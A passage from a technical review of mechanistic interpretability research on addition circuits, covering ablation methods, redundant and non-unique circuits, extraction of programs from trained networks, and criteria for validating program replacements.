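|---|---|---|---|
| Left path | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left path and right head | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both paths | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

All three proposals are perfectly faithful. Completeness rules out the left path on its own. If $K$ is the whole left path, removing it empties the circuit, which then scores 0.1, while the network still has its right path and scores 1. Minimality rules out the second proposal, because the right head does nothing without the neurons it feeds. Using a set $K$ is essential here because removing any single part from the full network changes nothing, so a researcher who removed parts one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

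Wang and colleagues used a similar example, with two parallel circuits joined by an OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, treats completeness as a separate problem and distinguishes OR gates from AND and ADDER gates.

Real models have this kind of redundancy too. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of this difference. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over.

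After they included the backup heads, the circuit seemed complete when they chose $K$ at random or removed whole groups of similar heads. But when they built up $K$ one component at a time to maximize the mismatch, the incompleteness score reached 87 per cent of the original lead. The circuit is therefore missing something, and the sets that revealed this had no obvious interpretation. Nobody can check every possible $K$, since even 26 components have about 67 million subsets.

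### What replaces a deleted part

To switch off a component, a researcher replaces its output with a chosen value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Noise ablation adds random noise to the representations of the input symbols and uses the output that results.

In the redundant adder, whether the left path passes even the test of faithfulness depends on the ablation method. Suppose we ablate the right path while the network computes 3 + 4. With mean ablation, the left path gives 7 a score of 1, the right path adds 0.08, and no other number gets more than 0.10. With resample ablation, the right path might supply its scores from 5 + 4, so that 7 and 9 tie at 1. If the network breaks ties at random, its accuracy over all sums is about 53 per cent with resample ablation, compared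 with 100 per cent with mean ablation.

Zero ablation also removes output that is the same for every sum, which averaging and resampling leave intact. For example, a component of a language model might raise the scores of all numbers equally, so that the model answers 3 + 4 with a number rather than a word. Zero can also be a value that the component never outputs, so setting it to zero may disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to addition.

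Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored the circuit from GPT-2 Small under different methods. Cutting individual connections instead of overwriting whole components raised the scores substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered them, as did treating all word positions alike. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular word positions. But the test that most closely matches this description gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

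The circuit's score also depends on whether we divide the total leads or average the percentages for each sum. Suppose the right answer's lead is 10 on one sum and 1 on another in the full network, and 5 and 2 in the circuit. Dividing the total leads gives 7/11, or 64 per cent, while averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging percentages gave a higher score for GPT-2 Small. Scores on single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree.

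These problems remain even when the right answer is known. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, one of which computes what proportion of the symbols so far are x's. One connection in that compiled network carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Three automated search methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit.

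This problem is limited because researchers can use the methods to answer different questions. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes a language model produce a number should use zero ablation. One who wants only the part that decides which number should replace activations with averages instead of zeros. But a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation method.

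### Circuits within circuits

A circuit can pass all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also does. Niels and Iván, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, gave a simple example that works well for addition. Suppose component $A$ computes the sum, a second component adds 1 to the answer, and a third subtracts 1. Removing either of the last two alone by zero ablation makes every answer wrong, so both seem necessary and the set of three passes. But $A$ also passes on its own, because removing both of the others leaves the answers unchanged.

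Minimality misses this because it checks one component at a time. If a researcher draws the two cancelling components as a single node, the full circuit is no longer minimal, though the computation is the same. The criteria also give an odd result for the circuit made up of $A$ and the component that adds 1, which counts as incomplete but can be made complete by removing part of it.

Niels and Iván assumed zero ablation for simplicity. Mean ablation would expose this particular pair, because replacing a constant output with its average changes nothing. It would not expose a pair in which one component added the first digit to the answer and the other subtracted it, because averaging either one alone would make most sums wrong, even though averaging both would leave every sum correct.

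Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the criteria with statistical tests that do not require searching through subsets. Three of the tests check for the properties of an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the network should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the network's, the test asks whether $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|<\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.1$ in their experiments.
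- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full network.
- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it, which presumably does nothing useful.

They applied the tests to six published circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
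|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | fail | pass | pass |
| Predicting a variable name in a Python comment | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing the sentence about Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Despite these failures, all four circuits from trained networks were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs. For the last two, this held even when the random subgraphs contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. But two of the four were larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the one for names, without much loss of faithfulness.

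The equivalence test can also be too strict or too lenient. It fails a circuit that does slightly worse than the network on every input, but passes one that does slightly better on half the inputs and far worse on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one. Most importantly, none of the tests checks whether a different circuit would have done just as well as the one a researcher proposed.

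### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could try every possibility. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is also addition modulo 2, so this is about the smallest adder possible. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

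Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One, "where-then-what", is to find a subgraph that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. They found 85 subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 labellings per subgraph, more than 45,000 in all.

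In the "what-then-where" approach, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons whose states match its intermediate steps, even when the researcher changes those states. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for both versions in the same network, 159 in total.

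A single neuron can show where some of the labellings come from. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Someone not limited to logic gates would say that it adds its inputs. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing neurons only as logic gates. The 85 subgraphs also did not have to be minimal, so some may be copies of others with unnecessary parts added, although Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest explanations did not single one out.

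XOR has only four input pairs, far fewer than addition modulo 113, so its answers are easy to reproduce by accident. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, which gives some support to the idea that harder tasks reduce the ambiguity. But widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subgraphs that reproduced their part of the computation. Nobody has made such a count for a network that adds multi-digit numbers, and it would hardly be feasible.

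More demanding interventions can rule out some candidate circuits. In the 2026 series *Which Circuit is it?*, the LessWrong author unruly abstractions trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons to compute XOR, and again found several subgraphs that gave perfect answers. Testing them on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range did not show which was best. The author then tried activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Several subgraphs passed perfectly when the author patched the subgraph itself, which tests whether it can restore the right answer (sufficiency) or spoil it (necessity).

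One subgraph performed best when the rest of the network was transplanted instead. These tests check whether the rest of the network can restore the answer without the subgraph, which would make the subgraph incomplete, and whether it can spoil the answer despite the subgraph. They would also show that the left path of the redundant adder is incomplete, because the right path can restore the correct sum by itself.

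However, the tests singled out only a set of neurons, since several circuits with different connections between those neurons received identical scores. The result also comes from a single toy network with four inputs, so it suggests that such tests can help but is weaker evidence that they usually will.

### When the search gives a different answer each time

In larger models, researchers cannot list all the circuits, so they rely on a search that returns one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much that circuit changes when the search is repeated under slightly different conditions. They studied three language models and a popular family of methods that use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that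 appear in either circuit. Two circuits of ten connections each that share five score 5/15, or 0.33.

Circuits found using new samples from the same set of example sentences had an average index of 0.56. Rephrasing the sentences lowered the index less, to an average of 0.80. Changing the method could lower it much more. For the task with years in one Llama model, two settings of the same method gave circuits with an index of only 0.086, yet the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs.

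That pair is good evidence that performance alone does not single out one circuit. Some of the other disagreements are weaker evidence, because the circuits matched the model poorly. For the task with names, the circuits in the same model had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different output from the model at least 69 per cent of the time. We should expect two circuits to differ if neither explains the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if at least 100 resamplings give an average index above 0.8.

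Agreement between circuits can be as misleading as disagreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a normal network with one that had three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. On proofs that both networks solved, the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.67, which suggests that the networks share much of their circuitry.

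But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by numerical order. If all heads tied, two unrelated networks would both list the first ten heads and appear identical. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.03. A comparison of groups of connections gave 0.16, about the same as their random baseline. These results remove the apparent evidence that the two networks share a circuit, but they don't show that either network contains several circuits for the same task, since Sheng and Fu compared one network with another.

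Other findings held up better. For example, Sheng and Fu identified parts that the sparse network's circuits used for proofs combining several rules but not for the single rules. Deleting these parts lowered accuracy on the combined proofs, to as low as 30 per cent, but left accuracy on the single rules above 99 per cent. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, how ties were handled and a random baseline along with any circuit.

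### A guarantee of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability with a mathematical guarantee. Their method, which can be added to any search procedure, deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this many times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as outside the circuit if the share that reject it exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

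With high statistical confidence, the certified decisions then stay the same after any

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or swaps one example. If each run keeps about a tenth of the examples and $\tau$ is 0.95, then $r=5$. For an adding network, a researcher could replace any five of the test sums without affecting these decisions.

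The certified circuits were more stable and often better. In language tasks they needed up to 80 per cent fewer connections for the same or higher accuracy, and in image recognition they were up to 56 per cent more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. This suggests that some of the variation between circuits came from components the search had picked up by accident.

The guarantee does not mean the circuit is unique, as the redundant adder shows. If the search always picks the left path because it is numbered first, the method will certify the left path as the circuit and the right path as outside it. If the search picks each path half the time, depending on the sample, the method will abstain on both and return a circuit that cannot add. Anani and colleagues certify that a given search will keep giving the same answer, but the same method could certify a different circuit if the search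 were different.

### "The" circuit or "a" circuit

On a sceptical reading, these results show that no subgraph can be called "the" addition circuit. If dozens of subgraphs pass the same tests, a researcher who presents one of them is partly describing the search procedure that found it. Méloux and colleagues attribute the expectation of a single explanation to a human preference for one coherent story, and they doubt that the usual criteria can meet that expectation.

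On the other reading, the multiplicity is a fact about the network. The redundant adder contains two sets of parts that add, so each is an addition circuit and it makes no sense to ask which is the real one. Trained networks often have more than they need, as with the surplus dimensions in Schiffman's cores. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Small developed backup heads because its training randomly switched off parts of the model, which makes spares useful. Méloux and colleagues also allow for a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

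Redundancy is a good reason to speak of "an addition circuit" when different parts do the same job in the intact network. It is a weaker reason when a part contributes only after an ablation has removed something else, because that part can add but normally does not. Redundancy does not help when researchers interpret the same parts in conflicting ways, and ablation does not resolve that conflict. A set of neurons cannot follow two different sequences of steps at the same level of description, but two accounts may describe one procedure at different levels, as some researchers argue for the Clock and the Pizza.

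Whether a path is called "the" addition circuit or "an" addition circuit matters to anyone who wants to change the network. A reader told that the left path is the addition circuit would expect the network to stop adding if that path were removed, but the network would still get every sum right.

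## Can a short program be extracted from a trained network?

Ablation can show which parts of a network perform addition without showing how they do it. A program is more informative because it specifies every step, and anyone can run it and compare its answers with the network's. Several research groups have therefore tried to turn trained networks into programs. Such a program explains the network only if it is much more compact than the network's weights.

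### What "compact" has to mean

A program's length can be judged against the size of a table of all the answers. For modular addition with $p=113$, the table has 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The line `return (a + b) % 113` has 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits per character. If $p$ rises to 1,009, the table grows to about 10 million bits, while the line grows by one character.

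Comparing a program's length with the size of the lookup table is uninformative for very small tasks. The table for XOR has only four bits, and no program in an ordinary language is that short.

However, the one-line program describes the task, not how a network performs it. Suppose a program for Fourier multiplication takes 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. Describing Nanda and colleagues' network also takes 29 bits for its five key frequencies, each chosen from 56, and 80 bits for its five fitted coefficients, if each takes 16 bits. The total is about 2,500 bits, or 3 per cent of the table's size.

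A researcher who claims that the network runs this program must also say where in the network each of its values can be found. The full cost is therefore

$$L = L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{constants}} + L_{\text{map}}.$$

The map can be the longest part of the description. The ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found run across 512 neurons, which makes 5,120 numbers, or about 82,000 bits. Adding the program brings the total close to the size of the table. Regularities in the network shorten the map. If each of the 433 well-fitted neurons corresponds to a single frequency, its entry needs only the name of that frequency and two numbers. With the other 79 neurons written out in full, the map shrinks to about 28,000 bits.

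If the program's length did not count the map from the network's activations to the program's variables, the map could do the adding by itself. A researcher could write the program `return answer` and define "answer" by a list that assigns a sum to each of the 12,769 patterns of activation. A complete account would also penalize any behaviour that the program gets wrong, as surprise accounting does.

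### From recurrent networks to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, an automatic method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. The method has four steps and works from the network's hidden state, the numbers that the network updates as it processes its input.

1. Train networks of increasing size until one gets every test example right, then look for the smallest that does.
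2. Simplify the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, because a change of coordinates in the hidden state can be undone by the weights that read it. MIPS looks for coordinates in which the weights are simple and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states for many inputs. If they fall into tight clusters, treat each cluster as a combination of bits. If they form a grid, treat them as whole numbers. A finite table then gives the next state and the output for every state and input.
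4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce this table, and insert them into a Python template.

The second step can greatly shorten the program. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, one version of the extracted program updates five variables with constants such as 190, 480 and −187. The simplified version moves each number one place along a queue and adds up the five numbers in it.

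For binary addition, the network reads one column of bits at a time, starting with the units. Its hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the labels that gave the shortest program. In that program, one bit is the output $s_i$ and the other is the carry $c_i$. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input bits and $\oplus$ stands for XOR, then

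$$s_i = x_i \oplus y_i \oplus c_i, \qquad c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } x_i+y_i+c_i > 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the column method taught in school, in base 2. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the program adds the two 1s in the units column, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column has a single 1 plus the carry, so the program again writes 0 and carries 1. The last column has only the carry, so the program writes 1, and the result is 100, or 4.

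Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to prove that this program agrees with ordinary addition for every pair of ten-bit numbers. The proof covers only the program. The evidence linking the program to the network is the four clusters and the examples that both got right. Michaud and colleagues did not test the program by putting it back into the network. Somani later did this kind of replacement, using programs in place of attention heads.

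MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 cases a network could do the task but MIPS did not produce a correct program for it. These failures include addition in every base from 3 to 7. For running totals that wrap around at a fixed number (the modulus), MIPS succeeded with a modulus of 3 and failed with every modulus from 4 to 8.

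These failures don't show that the networks lacked a short program. In bases 3, 4 and 5, the networks reached zero loss with a hidden state of two numbers, the same size as for binary addition. Michaud and colleagues name two general causes of failure. Noise can put a few wrong entries into the table of states, which makes the search for an exact formula fail. Some networks also store information in continuous values that do not form clusters.

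The search may also have been too narrow. Its brute-force part tried formulas of up to six symbols, but the obvious rule for a base-3 digit, $(x+y+c) \bmod 3$, needs seven: three inputs, two plus signs, the 3 and the remainder sign. This limit would not explain the failure with modulus 4, whose rule has no more symbols than the one for modulus 3.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained in the usual way. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In the paper's version, `select` determines which positions attend to which, `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions, an elementwise operation performs the function of an MLP layer, and `project` turns a value into scores for the possible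 outputs.

1. Rewrite the whole transformer as a program. Every route that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer, provided that a linear operation can stand in for each rescaling step.
2. Prune the program. Huang and colleagues replace inputs to its operations with constants and train a set of gates to find which replacements leave the output unchanged.
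3. Simplify what remains. They exchange fitted matrices and functions for entries from a library, such as "attend to positions with the same symbol", wherever the output allows it.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, the full program would have 16,201,616 lines, so Huang and colleagues prune it in stages without writing it out. The resulting three-line program attends equally to all positions to get each symbol's share of the string, then uses the shares as scores. For a one-layer transformer that does the same task, pruning reduced a 56-line program to one equivalent to the three-line program.

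Networks with different circuits can also yield the same program. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on this task from different random seeds. Pruning left seven different graphs but only one program, because the program does not record which head performs a step. For this simple task, extracting a program therefore avoids some of the ambiguity that arises when a search for subgraphs finds several different ones.

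Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the same complete output as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and compared them with the programs on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, some networks handled the longer inputs well, and the method found programs for all eight.

Binary addition was one of the other three. The best network trained on it got 50 per cent of sums right at the lengths used in training, 1.1 per cent at lengths from 51 to 100, and none at longer lengths. Because the network could not add reliably, the failure is weak evidence about how the method would perform on a transformer that can. The method also found no program for parity, a running total modulo 2, although the network for that task was right 94 per cent of the time at the lengths used in training.

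The successful extraction closest to addition is for a counting task, in which the network receives, for example, 12 and 16 and has to write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. The program finds each next number with a matrix that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on through a vocabulary of 150 numbers. The matrix takes up one line but works as a table of successors, so counting lines understates the length of a program that contains fitted matrices.

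For addition, a 90 per cent match would also be too lenient. The three-column rule that Quirke and Barez proposed fails on about 1.35 per cent of random five-digit sums, so a program using it would count as a successful extraction from a network that adds perfectly, even though the rule cannot handle a long cascade of carries.

Huang and colleagues attribute their failures to the networks, which they think probably rely on heuristics that have no short RASP program. Their results only partly support this. On another group of tasks, recognising patterns in strings, 14 networks handled inputs longer than those in training, but the method succeeded on only nine of them. They also examined six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths and poor beyond them. When they compared program and network only at training lengths, they could decompile three of the six. A network that works only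 over a limited range can therefore have a short program for that range, which matters for adders that handle a fixed number of digits.

### Training a network that is easy to read

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) change the network itself in *Weights to Code*. Their Discrete Transformer stores its intermediate results as a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its output to the list. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. Each small MLP reads just two numbers from the list. Early in training, a component can blend several inputs, but a falling "temperature" gradually forces it to choose among them.

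To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head always looks back the same distance or always picks the largest or smallest recent number. They then use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas that fit data, to describe each MLP. Finally, they start at the output, ignore inputs with very small weights, and trace the rest back to the original numbers.

For the sum of the last two numbers, the extracted program simplifies to $y_t = x_t + x_{t-1}$, but it can be much longer before simplification. Zhang and colleagues extracted a program from a network with more components than the task requires, and it was 78 lines long because several heads had learned to fetch the same number. A penalty on the output weights reduced it to 22 lines, with a typical error of about 0.0001. For the parity of the last two bits, the same penalty cut the program from 85 lines to 42,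 with an error of about 0.009.

The extracted program for a running total modulo 3 got every test case right, but it does not contain a remainder operation. The old total and the new number are each 0, 1 or 2, so their sum $s$ lies between 0 and 4. The program has ten fitted constants, which combine to roughly

$$f(s) = 0.90 + 0.155s - \frac{0.66}{s+0.59} - \frac{0.56}{s-2.53}.$$

| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
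|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(s)$ | 0.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $s \bmod 3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The formula is a curve through the five points that occur in the task. At $s=5$, which never occurs, it rounds to 1 instead of 2. Its ten constants take 80 bits at eight bits each, while a table of all nine pairs takes 14. For the same task, MIPS returned the remainder formula, which is shorter and general. But the curve may describe its own network more accurately, since training never required that network to handle a 5. MIPS also fitted its formula to recorded states, choosing the remainder because it was the simplest fit, and nobody tested whether the recurrent network would turn a 5 into a 2.

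| Task | MIPS | RASP decompilation | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | correct program | no program; network 50% accurate | program 99% accurate |
| Addition in bases 3 to 7 | no correct program | not reported | not reported |
| Running total modulo 2 | correct program | no program; network 94% accurate | correct program |
| Running total modulo 3 | correct program | not reported | correct program |
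| Running total modulo 4 to 8 | no correct program | not reported | not reported |
| Binary division by 3 | no correct program | not reported | program 67% accurate |

If the 99 per cent accuracy for binary addition refers to single bits, as many as one ten-bit sum in ten could still contain an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design may need more layers for longer inputs when a task must pass information from position to position, as addition does with carries.

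### Does the program carry over to an ordinary network?

A program extracted from a Discrete Transformer describes that transformer, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may work differently. Zhang and colleagues got different programs for the same task just by changing the constraints. To find the larger of two numbers, their network normally takes the previous number and adds the amount, if any, by which the current one exceeds it. When they removed the MLPs, the network instead learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

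Networks can learn binary addition in different ways. The recurrent network analysed with MIPS reads one column at a time, so it has to remember something like a carry. The network that Primozic studied received all the bits at once and added them without a carry bit. A researcher who assumed that the MIPS program also described Primozic's network would have searched for a carry bit that the network does not use.

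The constrained networks still show that ordinary training methods can find such programs, and they suggest what to look for in other networks. They could also help to test extraction methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that there is no established way to obtain known-correct circuits for real-world transformers, so it uses transformers built around a known program. Researchers compile the program into weights, then train a second transformer to perform the same computation with weights more like those of an ordinary network. An extraction method that can't recover the program from such a network has clearly missed something, but even a method that can might fail on a network that wasn't trained to contain a program.

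### How small an adder can be

An adder can be tiny if its designer knows the program in advance. The five-parameter transformer described in *Infinity Machine* is an extreme case. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (2026) explains the design of another small adder, which its author wrote by hand after seeing a challenge to train a ten-digit adder with fewer than 1,000 parameters.

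This transformer keeps a running total in a single activation. Its attention weakens with distance at a rate that makes each digit count ten times as much as the one after it. Answer digits that it has already written count as negative, so the total is always what remains to be written. At each step, the transformer outputs the largest digit that fits within that remainder.

When the transformer reaches the "=" in 58 + 67, it has a total of 125. One hundred fits into 125 once, so it outputs 1 and has 25 left. Ten fits into 25 twice, so it outputs 2 and has 5 left for the last digit. It doesn't carry between columns because it keeps the sum as a single number, as Primozic's network does.

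The transformer has 95 non-zero weights, or 36 excluding identity matrices, which only pass values along. Reusing part of the embedding reduces the number to 28. The author estimates that variants with other ways of encoding position could work with about 22, or about 12 excluding the embedding. At 64 bits each, 36 weights take about 2,300 bits, while a table would need an entry for each of $10^{20}$ pairs of numbers. But the 2,300 bits do not include a description of the architecture, and the author chose the rate of decay, an unusual form of attention and high-precision arithmetic specifically for this task.

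The author doubts that training could find this solution, because its output scores are so large that they would probably make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains at such high precision. Small handmade adders show that addition does not require a large mechanism, but not that a trained network with thousands of parameters contains a small one.

### Adding without a short program

A network might also add without following any short program. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The paper studies four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which the models read each number as a single symbol.

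Activation patching identified a circuit made up of the MLP layers and a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Probes could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards. Replacing the output of everything outside this circuit with its average preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness.

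Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Some others respond when one of the inputs falls within a certain range. Many small increases together give 158 the highest score as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. They counted a neuron as a match if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most and those the rule predicts. When they deleted the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell on prompts to which that rule applies.

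They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. A rough calculation supports placing the mechanism between the two. If each neuron's rule takes 30 bits to write down, the 3,200 rules for addition would take about 96,000 bits. A table of all sums up to 1,000 has 501,501 entries and takes about 5 million bits. The rules would be about fifty times shorter than the table and hundreds of times longer than a line of code.

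For defenders of the strict standard, such a mechanism answers addition questions but is not an addition circuit, because none of its rules adds. The rules' success on tested sums also gives little assurance about the rest. If the rules covered answers between 700 and 720 poorly, the network would get sums in that range wrong even though every rule worked as described. Nor is the mechanism dedicated to addition, since only about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator are unique to that operator.

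Others would reply that requiring a short program is too narrow a standard. A person who estimates the size of a sum, works out its last digit separately and combines the two is still adding. The neurons in Llama3-8B receive two numbers and raise the score of their sum, and the model needs few others in those layers to do it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a circuit because they define a circuit as a minimal set of connected components that performs the computation. If a short program were required, a model could add reliably and still contain no addition circuit.

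A bundle of rules may also turn out to be a short program that nobody has recognised. A neuron that is active for every answer ending in 5 could be a separate rule or one part of a wave with period 10. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B that work together in this way. Nikankin and colleagues had regarded such waves as only part of a more complex mechanism. Repeated failure to extract a short program is some evidence that a network has none, but not proof, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour.

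## Does the network still add when the program replaces the circuit?

A program extracted from a network can give the right sums even if the network reaches them in another way. To test whether the two use the same method, researchers can substitute the program for what it is supposed to explain. But they use the word "replacement" for three different experiments, which support different conclusions.

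### Three experiments called replacement

A whole-network swap runs the program in place of the network. If the answers agree, the researcher knows that the outputs are equal but learns nothing about the steps in between. The line `return (a + b) % 113` passes this test against any network that adds correctly, and so does a table of answers. Nanda and colleagues replaced the output scores with a fitted formula. This compares 113 numbers for each pair of inputs instead of one, but it doesn't test the steps inside the network either.

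The program may add better than the network it came from. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) replaced the trained weights of modular-addition networks with idealised cosine waves. For four of the five activation functions tested, the idealised networks got between 78 and 100 per cent of sums right, although the weights came from before grokking. This is good evidence that the structure for adding forms early. But the original network was still getting many sums wrong, which scoring only the program's answers would not show.

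A component swap replaces one part of the network and leaves every other weight unchanged, so the result is evidence about the original network. Comparing a copy with the original side by side is a weaker test. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared how the handmade curve detectors mentioned earlier and the natural ones responded to synthetic curves. Similar responses do not show whether the small differences would matter to later layers.

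In the third experiment, the researcher swaps a component and then retrains the network. This can show that a network containing the new part can do the task, but not that the original network worked that way, because training may adapt the other parts to the new one, find a way around it, or alter it. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, 14 of the models that both add and subtract started from the weights of a trained adder. Most soon did both accurately, but accuracy fell when the researchers reset the copied weights to their original values every 100 steps. The success of the retrained models is therefore not evidence that the original adder survived in them unchanged.

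### Four axioms for a valid replacement

A component swap requires translating between the network and the program, because the program may have one variable with the value 0.62 where the network has hundreds of activations. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses two translators at each stage. The abstraction function $\alpha_i$ turns the activations after stage $i$ into the program's values, and the concretisation function $\gamma_i$ turns the program's values back into activations.

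Let $t$ be the network and $h$ the program, each divided into the same number of stages. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ stages of the network, $t_{>i}$ the rest, and $h_i$ stage $i$ of the program. Each axiom requires an equality to hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ for a random input $x$.

| Axiom | Equality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | Both start from the input and hold the same values after stage $i$. |
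| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ | Given the network's values from the stage before, the program's stage $i$ produces the network's next values. |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | The program does stages 1 to $i$, the network does the rest, and the answer stays the same. |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ | The program does only stage $i$, and the answer stays the same. |

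The component axioms test each step separately, while the prefix axioms let errors build up. If every step of the program matches the network on 99 per cent of inputs, then after $i$ steps the two are guaranteed to match on at least $100-i$ per cent, which falls to zero after 100 steps.

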